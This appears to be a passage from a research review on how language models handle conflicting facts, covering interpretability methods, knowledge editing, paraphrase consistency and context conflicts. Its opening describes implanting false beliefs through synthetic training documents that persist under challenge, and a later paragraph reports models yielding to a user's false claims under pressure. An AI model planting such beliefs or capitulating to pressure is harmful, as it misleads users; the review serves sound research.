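Experiments by Slocum and colleagues show how the result depends on the claim the model learned first. They implanted 24 false facts in four groups. The first group concerned events after the model's original training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. The second, which included a false report about the golfer Dustin Johnson, contradicted recent news. The third contained plausible technical errors, and the fourth contained obvious falsehoods, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. For each fact, they usually trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

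The model generally began to favour the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the obvious falsehoods needed the most. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most tests, and it predicted success better than the model's own ratings of how plausible the facts were. With the amount of training held constant, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 hardly affected the more plausible claims, but it lowered the rate of answers consistent with one obvious falsehood from 80% to 50%.

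The model kept asserting most of the implanted claims when challenged directly. Telling it that its recent training had included something false, and asking it to reason from common sense, only slightly reduced the rate of false answers. It also kept defending the claims in four-turn arguments with another model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that false facts were less resistant to challenge when training tied them to a tag in the prompt. That method used only 200 to 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary implants, so the smaller number of documents may also have contributed.

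Obvious falsehoods were less stable. A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the original training data and three of the five that contradicted earlier news. Even detection doesn't prove that the model represents a claim as false, because the probes may be responding to other peculiarities of the synthetic documents, such as more words expressing surprise.

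The older claim sometimes appeared in the model's reasoning even when its final answer used the implanted one. After training Qwen3-32B on documents saying that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the researchers prompted it to reason at length about the baking temperature. In one answer, it gave 350 °F as the usual advice but still chose 450 °F.

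## Where competing answers sit inside the network and how one wins

A model's output probabilities can show that it has learned both Lyon and Geneva as Irène Maubert's birthplace, but not which parts of the network supply each city. To find those parts, researchers examine and alter the numbers the network computes as it produces an answer.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 series, has 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads, and a feed-forward part. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens' lists into the current token's list, and the feed-forward part then works on each list separately. Both parts add their output to the list instead of replacing it:

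x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's list by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding matrix, to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

In the prompt "Irène Maubert was born in", the model predicts the city from the list of numbers for "in", which at first contains nothing about Maubert. According to earlier research, feed-forward parts in the early layers add information about a person to the list for that person's name, and attention in later layers carries it to the last token. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied this process in questions with several right answers. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Attention in the middle layers carried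 the subject to the last token, and the feed-forward parts then raised the logits of all three answers, including any the model had already given. From layer 28 onwards, attention and the feed-forward parts both lowered the logits of the answers already given. The experiment shows that ordinary recall can promote several answers to one question at once, although these answers did not contradict each other.

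### Reading and replacing intermediate states

The logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a point before the last layer. This gives the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. If the probability of "Lyon" rises from 0.20 to 0.35 across a layer's attention part, then by this measure that part contributed 0.15.

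These contributions can be misleading. The unembedding matrix fits the output of the last layer, and earlier layers may encode an answer in a form the matrix does not translate correctly. Equal changes in a logit also produce unequal changes in probability. Raising a token's logit by 1 increases its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but a token that starts at 0.01 rises only to 0.027. A late layer can therefore appear more important than an early one that added just as much to the logit.

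Activation patching tests whether a component affects the answer by changing the network's state, which the logit lens only reads. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the output of a component such as one layer's attention block, and inserts it in place of the same component's output on another prompt. If inserting an output from a run that produced Geneva raises Geneva's probability, that output can influence the choice.

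Contradictory training makes it hard to find a suitable prompt to copy activations from. Another question about Maubert activates the same two answers, and copying from a question about someone else born in Geneva also brings in information about that person. Cross-model activation patching avoids both problems by copying activations from a second model that learned only one of the two answers.

### Two models trained on the same people

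Pham and colleagues used all of these methods on their 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two conflicting biographies. They trained a conflicted model on all 3,000 biographies and a clean model on one biography per person, both from the same base model. Niels Cavalli, for example, attends the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The test prompt repeats the text that the two biographies share and stops after "University of". Every invented name begins with a different token, so the next token identifies the university.

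The researchers did this with GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT-2.7B (a Meta model from 2022) and Qwen3-4B. They removed any invented names that appeared in OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, so that the models would not already have information about the names that remained.

In GPT-2 XL, the clean and conflicted models diverge at about layer 40 of 48. From there, entropy measured with the logit lens approaches 0 in the clean model and rises towards 1 in the conflicted one. The pattern is broadly similar in the other three models. Pham and colleagues do not state the unit of entropy. A value near 1 would match an even split between two universities if the unit is bits, but about 2.7 equally likely answers if it is nats.

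The output probabilities suggest that the entropy is in bits. Before any patching, the conflicted GPT-2 XL favoured one of a person's two answers by an average of 27 percentage points. If the two answers had all the probability, that gap would mean about 63.5% for one and 36.5% for the other, with an entropy of 0.95 bits or 0.66 nats. This is only a rough check, because it uses an average gap and ignores all other tokens. The model had almost no overall preference for the original biographies over the added ones. The original answer led by an average of 1.7 points, because leads in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

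To test individual layers, the researchers took attention outputs from people who had the same university or employer but no conflicting biography. In GPT-2 XL, patches at layers 43 and 44 had the largest effects. At layer 44, inserting an output for the original answer raised that answer's average lead from 1.7 points to 7.3, while inserting one for the added answer gave the added answer a lead of 3.8 points. Both shifts are much smaller than the typical 27-point gap for one person, which helps explain why most patches did not change the model's first choice.

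Pham and colleagues counted how often a patch in GPT-2 XL or Qwen3-4B made the inserted answer the model's first choice when it had not been before. In GPT-2 XL, this flip rate was usually 10% to 20% for universities and 5% to 15% for employers. Cross-model patching raised the highest rate for employers from 17% to 27%, at layer 44, but made little difference for universities. In Qwen3-4B, standard patching reached 70%, and cross-model patching did about as well at most layers.

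Some patches lowered the probability of the answer they were supposed to promote. Copying from the clean model reduced this problem for employers but worsened it for universities. Differences between people can't explain the remaining failures, because the prompt was about the same person in both models.

The clean model was trained on fewer biographies, so its training data might also have differed in how often each university and employer appeared. To check this, the researchers built another clean collection that gave the conflicting facts to new people, with one biography each. The cross-model results were almost the same.

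### A few heads near the end

Each attention layer combines many heads, most of which may be irrelevant to a given fact. Pham and colleagues therefore calculated how much each head's output added directly to an answer's logit, then used cross-model patching on the heads that contributed most. The flip rate rose steeply as they replaced more heads, then levelled off.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Attention heads | Where the steep rise ends |
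|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,200 | About 5% of heads (60) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 16 | 512 | About 5% (26) |
| OPT-2.7B | 2.7 billion | 32 | 1,024 | About 2% (20) |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 billion | 36 | 1,152 | About 2% (23) |

Single-layer patches may have worked poorly in GPT-2 XL because the relevant information is spread over more heads. This explanation, based on the head counts, is more specific than the researchers' first suggestion that newer and larger models handle noise better. But four models that also differ in architecture and training data are too few to test it properly.

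They repeated the head experiments with real facts from Marjanović and colleagues' DynamicQA dataset. Flip rates levelled off in the same way, and the most influential heads were again mostly in the last layers, though in Llama and OPT some were in the first layer, where the logit lens is least reliable. The test extends the finding beyond invented biographies, but DynamicQA uses editing histories as a proxy for disagreement among the training documents.

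Pham and colleagues looked for a shared conflict circuit, a single set of attention heads that resolves every kind of conflict, and found only weak evidence for one. The results for universities and employers also differed, which counts against such a circuit because both conflicts came from biographies of the same form.

### Running the model twice

Changing several heads at once can produce unexpected results, because altering an early head changes the input to later ones. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) studied this problem in context-memory conflicts. They gave Gemma-2b, a small Google model, a false statement about a country's capital and asked it for the capital. Then they removed individual heads by setting each one's output to zero.

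Some heads reversed their role when the false statement became more persuasive. Removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 13 percentage points when the false claim was a single sentence, but lowered it by 17 points when a coherent paragraph supported the claim. Two of the four most influential "memory heads", which had seemed to promote the remembered answer, reversed this way. *Memory vs. Context?* concludes that changing a single head may not steer a model reliably.

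Changes that helped individually could also work against each other when combined. With the persuasive paragraph in the prompt, the remembered capital had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14.

Li, Chen and Tong designed a method called JUICE, short for "Just Run Twice", to deal with both problems. It uses as few as four examples to score heads by how much scaling their output up or down favours the desired answer. It keeps only heads that don't reduce that answer's probability under any type of conflict, and typically selects the best five. The model then runs once without changes while the program saves these heads' outputs. On the second run, the program adds a multiple of each saved output to the same head's output, using a positive multiple to amplify the head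 or a negative one to weaken it. The corrections come from the unaltered first run, so changing an early head doesn't distort the correction to a later one.

In Gemma-2b, JUICE raised the average accuracy of remembered answers from 0.2% to 73.4% when a persuasive paragraph contradicted them. A version of JUICE that ran the model only once reached 52.7%. Accuracy without a contradictory passage rose from 78.1% to 79.1%.

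Pham and colleagues use this procedure to steer between two stored answers by amplifying the heads that contribute to one of them. JUICE succeeds in context-memory conflicts, but it may not work as well here, because a head can copy the false capital directly from the prompt, while both of Maubert's birthplaces have to come from the parameters.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found that copying and recall also respond differently to steering. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states while reading relevant and irrelevant passages, then added multiples of that difference during later runs. A multiple of 3 in one direction was enough to make models copy a false answer they would otherwise have ignored. Restoring the remembered answer took a multiple of 30, worked only at the position of the false answer in the prompt, and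 made the output less fluent. These experiments can't show whether switching between two remembered answers would be easier or harder.

### Whether each answer has its own circuit

Pham and colleagues interpret their results as competition between separate circuits, one for each answer, in which the stronger signal determines the output. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. Under this interpretation, one set of heads would promote Ukopnwm and another Ohfgrgr, and no further mechanism would select between them.

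The claim that the stronger signal wins follows almost directly from how a transformer works. The final logits are approximately the sum of what every component adds, and greedy decoding always picks the answer with the largest total. It doesn't follow that competing answers have separate circuits, because one component can add to both totals. Suppose one head adds 2 to Lyon's logit and 1 to Geneva's, while another adds 1 to Lyon's and 2.5 to Geneva's. Both heads contribute to both cities, and Geneva wins by 3.5 to 3, which gives it 62% of the probability if there are no other candidates.

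Li, Chen and Tong show mathematically that such sharing can arise from ordinary training. Their simplified transformer has two layers with one head each and learns both to recall facts and to copy from the prompt. The head in the second layer performs both tasks. When a prompt sets them against each other, the model gives the remembered answer if:

exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃

C₂ is how strongly the head attends to the subject, and C₄ is the strength of the stored association between the subject and its answer. C₁ and C₃ are the corresponding quantities for the answer in the prompt. The relative strengths depend partly on how many examples of each task the model saw in training. In this model, the stronger signal determines the output, and there is no separate circuit for each answer.

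The patching evidence does not rule out shared components either. By layer 44, the attention output from another Ukopnwm graduate's run may already contain the university's name. Inserting it into Cavalli's run can make Ukopnwm win even if the model normally settles the conflict elsewhere. A failed patch is also hard to interpret, because later layers can compensate for a change to an earlier one. This self-repair appeared in earlier experiments that removed whole layers.

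The evidence for separate circuits would be stronger if removing one set of heads lowered Ukopnwm's logit for Cavalli but left Ohfgrgr's unchanged, and removing another set did the reverse. The researchers would also have to choose the heads on some prompts and test them on others, because Li, Chen and Tong found role reversals.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the feed-forward parts. Pham and colleagues patched only attention because they found that it contributed more to the probabilities of the two answers, but Yan and Jia found that the feed-forward parts promoted answers much more strongly than attention did. The studies used different models and questions, and one recorded changes in probability while the other recorded logits. Feed-forward parts could therefore have raised both universities' logits earlier, with attention affecting the probabilities only once few other candidates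 remained. Late attention would then help choose between the answers, but the answers themselves might come from shared feed-forward parts.

The training setup also limits the conclusions. Each model learned the conflicts through additional training on a small set of similar biographies, with 40 passes for GPT-2 XL and 20 for Qwen3-4B. A model may store claims about Maubert differently if they are scattered through its original training data. The two claims in each conflicting pair had equal support, so the experiment does not show how a majority of 70 documents to 30 would affect the circuits. Pham and colleagues did not investigate why a model favoured one university over the other for a particular person. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences between models might be due to chance.

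### Old and new values after an edit

Knowledge editing is another way to study two values for one attribute, because it adds a new answer to a model that already has an old one. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied two common methods, ROME and MEMIT, which change feed-forward weights in one or a few layers. An edit might make a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". The usual test checks only whether the model gives the new answer, not whether the old one is gone, though developers often describe editing as overwriting a fact.

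The researchers looked for a small set of weights that every edit depends on. They trained one mask for all the facts, which is a list of positions in the edited weight matrix to set to zero. In GPT-2 XL after ROME edits, the mask zeroed 10% of the edited layer's weights. With the mask, the old answer was more probable than the new one for 82% of edits not used to train it, compared with 0.2% before masking. Across two editing methods and three models, the figure was between 68% and 82%.

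A mask trained on other facts could not have learned that Curie discovered radium, so the old answer must have survived somewhere in the network. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress the old fact without erasing it. Using the logit lens, they found that an edit inserts an unusually strong signal at the edited layer. Later attention parts focus on this signal, while later feed-forward parts process the old and new answers in broadly similar ways. Applying the mask during editing reduced the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%.

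An edit leaves most of the network unchanged, which makes the old fact's survival less surprising. The edits were also much stronger than ordinary learning. GPT-2 XL assigned an average probability of 0.045 to correct answers before editing and 0.87 to the new answers after ROME edits. Lyon and Geneva would compete under different conditions if the model had learned both from a mixture of documents, with every layer changing throughout.

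*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compares several ways of introducing a new answer, including fine-tuning, which is closer to how the models learned the invented biographies. It also finds that attention in the middle and later layers does most to promote the new answer, but it attributes the suppression of the old answer to attention and feed-forward parts together, in the middle layers. Attention near the end of the network therefore seems important to which answer wins, but this doesn't mean the model stores either answer there.

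A prefix, or text placed before the question, can also bring the old answer back without any change to the weights. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) tests this on a model edited with MEMIT, in which the old answer loses support in the later layers. When the prefix is added, the old answer regains support there, and the model's internal states become more like those of the unedited model. The paper cautions that the logit lens can show that the old answer emerges in a similar way, but not that the edited model has returned to the same computation.

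O'Neill and colleagues tested whether storing new facts more separately in a network would reduce interference between them. In a variant of their twenty-fact sequence, they gave each fact its own set of extra parameters and penalized overlap between the directions in which these parameters read the network's state. Average overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit. Overlap was already very low, so the penalty had little to remove. The facts also concerned different subjects, whereas the competing answers Lyon and Geneva would have to share the information that identifies Maubert.

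## Why answers change with wording and surrounding text

A model may name a different birthplace for Irène Maubert when a user rewords the question. Paraphrase consistency, the fraction of pairs of wordings that receive the same answer, measures how stable the model's answers are. Suppose ten wordings of the question produce Lyon seven times and Geneva three times. Of the 45 possible pairs of wordings, 21 match on Lyon and 3 match on Geneva, so the consistency is 24/45, or about 53%.

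If one of ten answers is Geneva and the other nine agree, the score falls to 80%. An even split gives 44%, the lowest possible score with ten wordings and only two different answers. The score also doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so a model that named Paris as everyone's birthplace would score 100%.

### Measurements from 2021 to 2026

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) measured this with ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Two patterns for the same relation are "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___". Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested BERT and related models, which are small and fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. To make the task easier, they let the models choose only among answers that were correct for some item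 in the same relation. The most consistent model, BERT-large, averaged 61.1% consistency, with 92% on capital cities and 44% on owners. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but chose Madagascar when the wording was "is native to" and Luxembourg when it was "-born person".

In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found contradictions in ParaRel, such as both Sony and Nintendo being listed as the maker of the SNES-CD. They removed such duplicates before testing two remedies. Using larger models helped a little, with LLaMA's consistency rising from 67% at 7 billion parameters to 71% at 65 billion. Searching Wikipedia before answering helped more. Atlas, a model built to do this, has only 330 million parameters but scored 74%, meaning about a quarter of the pairs still disagreed.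 Without the search, it scored 60%. Atlas's answers tended to be more consistent when its searches returned similar passages for different wordings.

More recent tests use full questions and let models answer freely. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions and problems. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove any whose meaning had changed. They used deterministic decoding so that random sampling could not cause differences in the answers.

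Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than about five percentage points, but results on individual questions changed much more. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-3.5 answered 9.1% correctly in their original wording and 7.1% on average across the wordings. Yet its grade varied with the wording on 39.8% of the questions. The highest such rate for any model on any test was 47%. The newest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, date from 2025, and later systems may do better.

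These rates aren't directly comparable to ParaRel's. Answers to factual questions were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If Maubert was born in Lyon, a model that answered Geneva under one wording and Turin under another would count as stable, because both answers are incorrect. But a set of wordings counted as conflicting if even one grade differed.

Some of the disagreements may also come from faulty paraphrases. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the sampled pairs had exactly the same meaning. If 5% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had five, about 23% of questions would have at least one faulty one. But not every fault would change the answer, and the researchers reached the same conclusions after a stricter check with several judges.

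Rewording a question can also change a model's answer on multiple-choice tests. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70% to 85% of questions on average, and two to four different answers for the rest.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Elazar and colleagues also tried to make BERT more consistent by adding a penalty to its training loss:

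L = λ Σ [D(Qₙ‖Qₘ) + D(Qₘ‖Qₙ)] + L_words

Qₙ and Qₘ are the model's probabilities for the possible answers under two wordings, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the sum covers every pair of wordings. L_words is BERT's ordinary loss for predicting missing words, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If Lyon has a probability of 0.7 under one wording and 0.4 under another, and Geneva is the only other possible answer, the penalty for that pair is 0.376 nats. The penalty is zero if Lyon has the same probability under both.

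Training BERT-base on three relations, with a penalty for inconsistent answers, raised its consistency on 25 other relations from 58.2% to 64.0% and its accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Nearly half of the consistency gain came from training on the ParaRel sentences alone, since a model trained without the penalty reached 60.9%. In a separate reading test, the improved model did no better than the original on reworded questions.

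When the researchers kept the penalty but removed the ordinary loss, consistency rose to 80.8% and accuracy fell to 16.9%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 24.4%. The penalty trains the model to give the same answer across wordings, whether or not that answer is true.

The penalty doesn't require a model to forget a disagreement either. It is zero for a model that gives Lyon a probability of 0.7 and Geneva 0.3 under every wording, and also for one that gives Lyon a probability of 1 under every wording. But a model that has learned to answer Lyon when the wording resembles a newspaper and Geneva when it resembles a reference work would incur a penalty, so this training would push it to discard what it has learned about which kinds of sources give which answer.

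Faghih and colleagues had the model reword the question, a remedy that leaves its parameters unchanged. They report that this recovered some correct answers the model had missed under the original wording. Taking the most frequent grade across the researchers' own checked paraphrases did not have the same benefit on SimpleQA, where accuracy changed by −3.4 to +0.1 points, depending on the model.

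### Three causes that look alike

A change in wording can make the model draw on a different group of sources, as the weighted sum over source types predicts. If the model never firmly learned the fact, small differences in wording can also decide which of several weak guesses it gives. Or the wording itself may suggest an answer, regardless of what the documents about Maubert contain. This may be why BERT chose Madagascar for Adriaan Pauw, since writers often use "native to" for plants and animals, and Madagascar is known for both.

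There is some evidence that answers change with wording because the model learned the fact weakly. BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 65.2% of pairs for facts that it got right under at least one wording, and in 48.1% of pairs for other facts. Elazar and colleagues also found that models were more consistent on the relations where they were more accurate. But even for the facts BERT-large had apparently learned, the two answers differed in more than a third of pairs.

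However, one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. Faghih and colleagues treat the questions a model answers correctly under at least one wording as an approximate upper limit on what it knows. If a model had a 10% chance of guessing correctly each time, at least one of ten independent guesses would be correct 65% of the time. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies questions that a model answers correctly until someone rewords them. It more cautiously describes these failures as a practical sign of unstable knowledge, because it is hard to determine directly whether a model knows a fact.

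Elazar and colleagues suspected that conflicting sources also contribute. Wikipedia was the main source of BERT's training text but only a small part of the text for RoBERTa, a similar model. RoBERTa-large was less consistent than BERT-large (56.3% versus 61.1%). The researchers suggested that RoBERTa's additional text had contradicted some of Wikipedia's facts or caused the model to forget them. This remains a guess, because the two models differ in other ways and the researchers did not search the text for contradictions.

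The effect of wording is easier to demonstrate. All the models that Hagström and colleagues examined were sensitive to awkward phrasing, such as "died at Edinburgh" instead of "died in Edinburgh". Yes-or-no questions can influence the answer even more. Earlier research had found that models tend to agree with whatever such a question asserts, so Sun and colleagues avoided relying on just one to establish what a model believes. A model might answer yes to both "Was Maubert born in Lyon?" and "Was Maubert born in Geneva?" without having learned anything about her.

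Researchers could separate the causes by taking a model with a searchable training corpus and counting the documents that support each answer. They could then ask the same questions about invented names that appear nowhere in the corpus.

| Cause | Facts whose answers change, compared with stable ones | The same wordings with an unknown name |
|---|---|---|
| The wording recalls different sources | More disagreement among their documents, with each answer commonest in text phrased like the question | No regular preference for the answers given for the real person |
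| The fact was never firmly learned | Fewer documents, whether or not these agree | Similar instability |
| The wording suggests an answer | No necessary difference in their documents | The same wording favours the same answer |

The comparison would have to match facts by their total number of documents. A model learns a fact with 1,000 documents better than one with ten, but the larger set is also more likely to include a contradiction. Among facts with about 100 documents each, a researcher could compare facts on which all the documents agree to facts on which they split 70 to 30. If disagreement causes the changes, the model's answers should be less consistent for the split facts.

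A still better test would be to train a second model on the same corpus without the minority documents. If answers became stable only for the facts whose minority documents were removed, the contradictions must have caused the changes. Pham and colleagues trained clean and conflicted models on invented biographies that would suit this test, but they prompted the models with text from the biographies, not with reworded questions.

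Knowing that a text appeared in training would not be enough to predict whether a model's answers stay consistent when the wording changes. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared sentences from models' training data with sentences the models had not seen, and found no difference in how consistent the models were across paraphrases. The task was to judge causal relations, which is harder than recalling a birthplace. The comparison also did not measure how often each claim appeared in training or whether other documents contradicted it.

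### Text that supplies an answer and text that selects one

Text before a question can change a model's answer by stating a new one, which the model may copy. It can also change the answer without stating the new one, by making a different stored answer fit the context better. Only the second effect shows that the model had more than one answer available.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how often models repeat a false statement from the prompt, using 450 questions, mainly about films and other creative works. One false sentence came before each question, such as a claim that David Nutter directed a film actually directed by Gus Trikonis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When Claude had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, it followed the false sentence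 85.1% of the time, and 71.7% of the time for the best-known third of subjects. Popularity may not be the only influence, since Marjanović and colleagues found that added text is less likely to change a model's answers about facts that change over time.

The instructions mattered even more. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Claude then gave the false answer 7.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 6.1%, but DeepSeek V3 still gave it 70.8% of the time. When he told them to rely only on the document, all five models gave the false answer every time.

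Sun and colleagues gave similar instructions to GPT-5.2, but it still did badly when a plausible passage contradicted its usual answer. Their passages were longer, and their questions came from datasets in which more than one answer has real support. GPT-5.2 may therefore have already partly learned the contrary answer, which would make it easier for a passage to lead the model to give that answer. The two studies also used different models and scoring methods, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

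Joshi and colleagues provide better evidence that context can affect which answer a model gives. They propose that a model groups sources that tend to be truthful into a "persona", infers from the context whether such a source wrote the text, and answers accordingly. To test this, they gave the Alpaca assistant model 20 questions with true answers, followed by an unrelated question about a common misconception. Ten examples were not enough, but 20 made Alpaca substantially more truthful, even though they didn't contain the answer to the new question.

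The question alone also partly predicted whether the answer would be true. Joshi and colleagues trained a linear probe to make this prediction from Alpaca's internal state just before it answered. The probe did better than chance, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%. They suggest that the model was responding to the style of the question or to a false assumption in it.

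Training Alpaca on true answers raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions, while training it on false answers lowered it from 39% to 10%. Ordinary question-and-answer training produced no gain, so practice with the format can't explain the improvement. But on a second set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54.2% to 59.4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

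The researchers then tested whether a model works out both answers before choosing one. In their small model of invented authors, each operation symbol had a true meaning and a false one. For example, a symbol might mean addition to reliable authors and subtraction to unreliable ones, so the same equation could end in 5 or 1. Each equation began with an author's name, which indicated whether that author was reliable. The researchers used probes to look for both the true and the false answer in the model's internal state just before it gave its result.

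| Author | Probe for the true answer | Probe for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Least reliable | 92.7% (unrelated operation: 47.8%) | 96.4% (24.6%) |
| Most reliable | 100% (46.3%) | 79.3% (23.9%) |

The percentages in brackets come from probes trained to find the result of an unrelated operation. If the probes were doing the arithmetic themselves, they would do well on this task too. Both answers were much easier to recover than the unrelated result, even when the model was imitating an author who would give only one of them. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and outputs the one that fits the persona.

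We would expect this behaviour if "According to the newspaper" and "According to the encyclopaedia" led a model to different birthplaces for Maubert. But the model tested had only four layers, the source was always named, and both answers could be calculated from the numbers in the equation, whereas a birthplace would have to be retrieved from memory. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, so the result is stronger evidence that both answers were present than that the model picked between them.

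The context can also include a description of the person asking. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared factual answers from 25 models on 15 topics when the prompts described users from different demographic groups. The answers had an average similarity of 0.8555, where identical text would score 1. Models were more consistent on stable subjects, such as the leaders of the G7 countries, than on changing or contested ones, such as the job market. The score measures similarity of meaning across whole answers, so a lower score could mean that the answers included different facts rather than contradictory ones.

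### How contradictions in training affect trust in the prompt

Training on inconsistent documents can also affect how much a model relies on its prompt. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university and major. They tested whether a model could recall these details and extract a new person's details from the prompt. They also tested which source it followed when the prompt contradicted its memory.

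When each biography appeared only once in a document, the model learned to recall details from memory but not to read them from the prompt. It learned both skills when documents contained two differently worded biographies of each person, because it could copy a detail in the second biography from the first. But it then followed the prompt in nearly every conflict between the prompt and its memory, even though it gave the correct details from memory a probability of 99.8% when nothing contradicted them.

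Kim and colleagues next replaced 1% of the details in the first biographies with random wrong values, leaving the second ones correct. At first the model still tended to answer from the prompt, but later in training it tended to answer from memory. Copying from the first biography was now right only 99% of the time, so memory became the more accurate source once the model's recall passed 99%.

This created another problem. The model saw everyone equally often and eventually memorized their details so well that it made little use of the prompt. Its accuracy at reading details about new people fell to 31.5%. The researchers then made each person's frequency in the corpus proportional to 1/r, where r is the person's rank, so that the most common person would appear 50,000 times as often as the rarest. With this corpus, accuracy on new people was 84.0%. The model relied on memory for common people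 and on the prompt for rare ones, sometimes even when it could recall the rare person's details. An uneven corpus without errors did not produce this balance.

The errors made up only about 0.5% of the details in the corpus and were scattered at random. The experiment therefore shows that a few contradictions can make a model rely less on its prompt, but not how the model would handle a fact such as Maubert's birthplace, on which 70 documents disagree with 30. A model that has learned to rely on its memory might even be harder to correct on such a fact with a single reliable document.

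Kim and colleagues saw the same shift from favouring the prompt to favouring memory in Pythia models saved at different stages of training. This fits their explanation, although real training text differs from the artificial corpus in many other ways. Further training on instructions reversed the preference for memory. Pythia-6.9B answered from memory in 86.8% of conflicts before this training and 18.3% afterwards, while OLMo-7B's rate fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. A base model and the assistant made from it can therefore respond very differently to the same passage.

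Conversation can also change a model's answers without any evidence that its training documents disagree. Dutta and colleagues had a simulated user contradict a model's correct answer, confidently state a false one, repeat it and then appeal to authority. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer in 95.8% of cases and Qwen 3.5 9B in 55.4%. The researchers did not check whether either answer appeared in the training data, and a model could accept a false answer under this pressure even if the claim was never in its training data.

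## Why answers change between languages

A model may answer Lyon when asked in French where Irène Maubert was born, and Geneva when asked in German. The training data may be contradictory, with most French documents giving Lyon and most German ones giving Geneva. Or the data may be consistent, with only French documents mentioning Maubert and all of them giving Lyon. In that case, the model fails to retrieve the fact when asked in German and guesses a plausible city instead.

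*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, reports that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposing stances on Crimea. If such claims dominate the text in each country's language, a model learns incompatible answers. Answers can also differ when no document contradicts another. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German. German web pages agree on this, but pages in other languages rarely mention it, so a model that answers correctly in German may fail in Japanese.

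When the documents disagree, the language of a question is a clue to the source, like the style of a prompt. Suppose 60 of the 100 documents about Maubert are French and 40 are German, and 54 of the French ones and 16 of the German ones give Lyon. The best prediction then gives Lyon a probability of 90% in French and 40% in German. A model could reach these probabilities by storing what it learns in each language separately, or by sharing everything between languages and using the language of the question as a clue.

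### Disputed territories and inventions

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, took 251 disputed territories from a list on English Wikipedia. They asked models, in English and in each claimant's main language, which claimant each territory belongs to, for a total of 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages. The list names a single controlling country for 161 of the territories.

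A March 2023 version of GPT-4 usually named the country in control of a disputed territory, even when the question was in a rival claimant's language. But it did so more often in the controlling country's language (76.9% of answers) than in rival claimants' languages (63.2%).

The gap was wider in BLOOM, an open multilingual base model. The 7.1-billion-parameter version favoured the controlling country 71.6% of the time in that country's language and 36.9% in the others. BLOOMZ, which was further trained on instructions, scored 67.1% and 48.9%. For these models, however, the researchers compared the probabilities of the country names, which may partly reflect how common each name is. Spanish text presumably mentions Spain more often than Morocco, so a model could favour Spain as the owner of Ceuta without having learned anything about the dispute.

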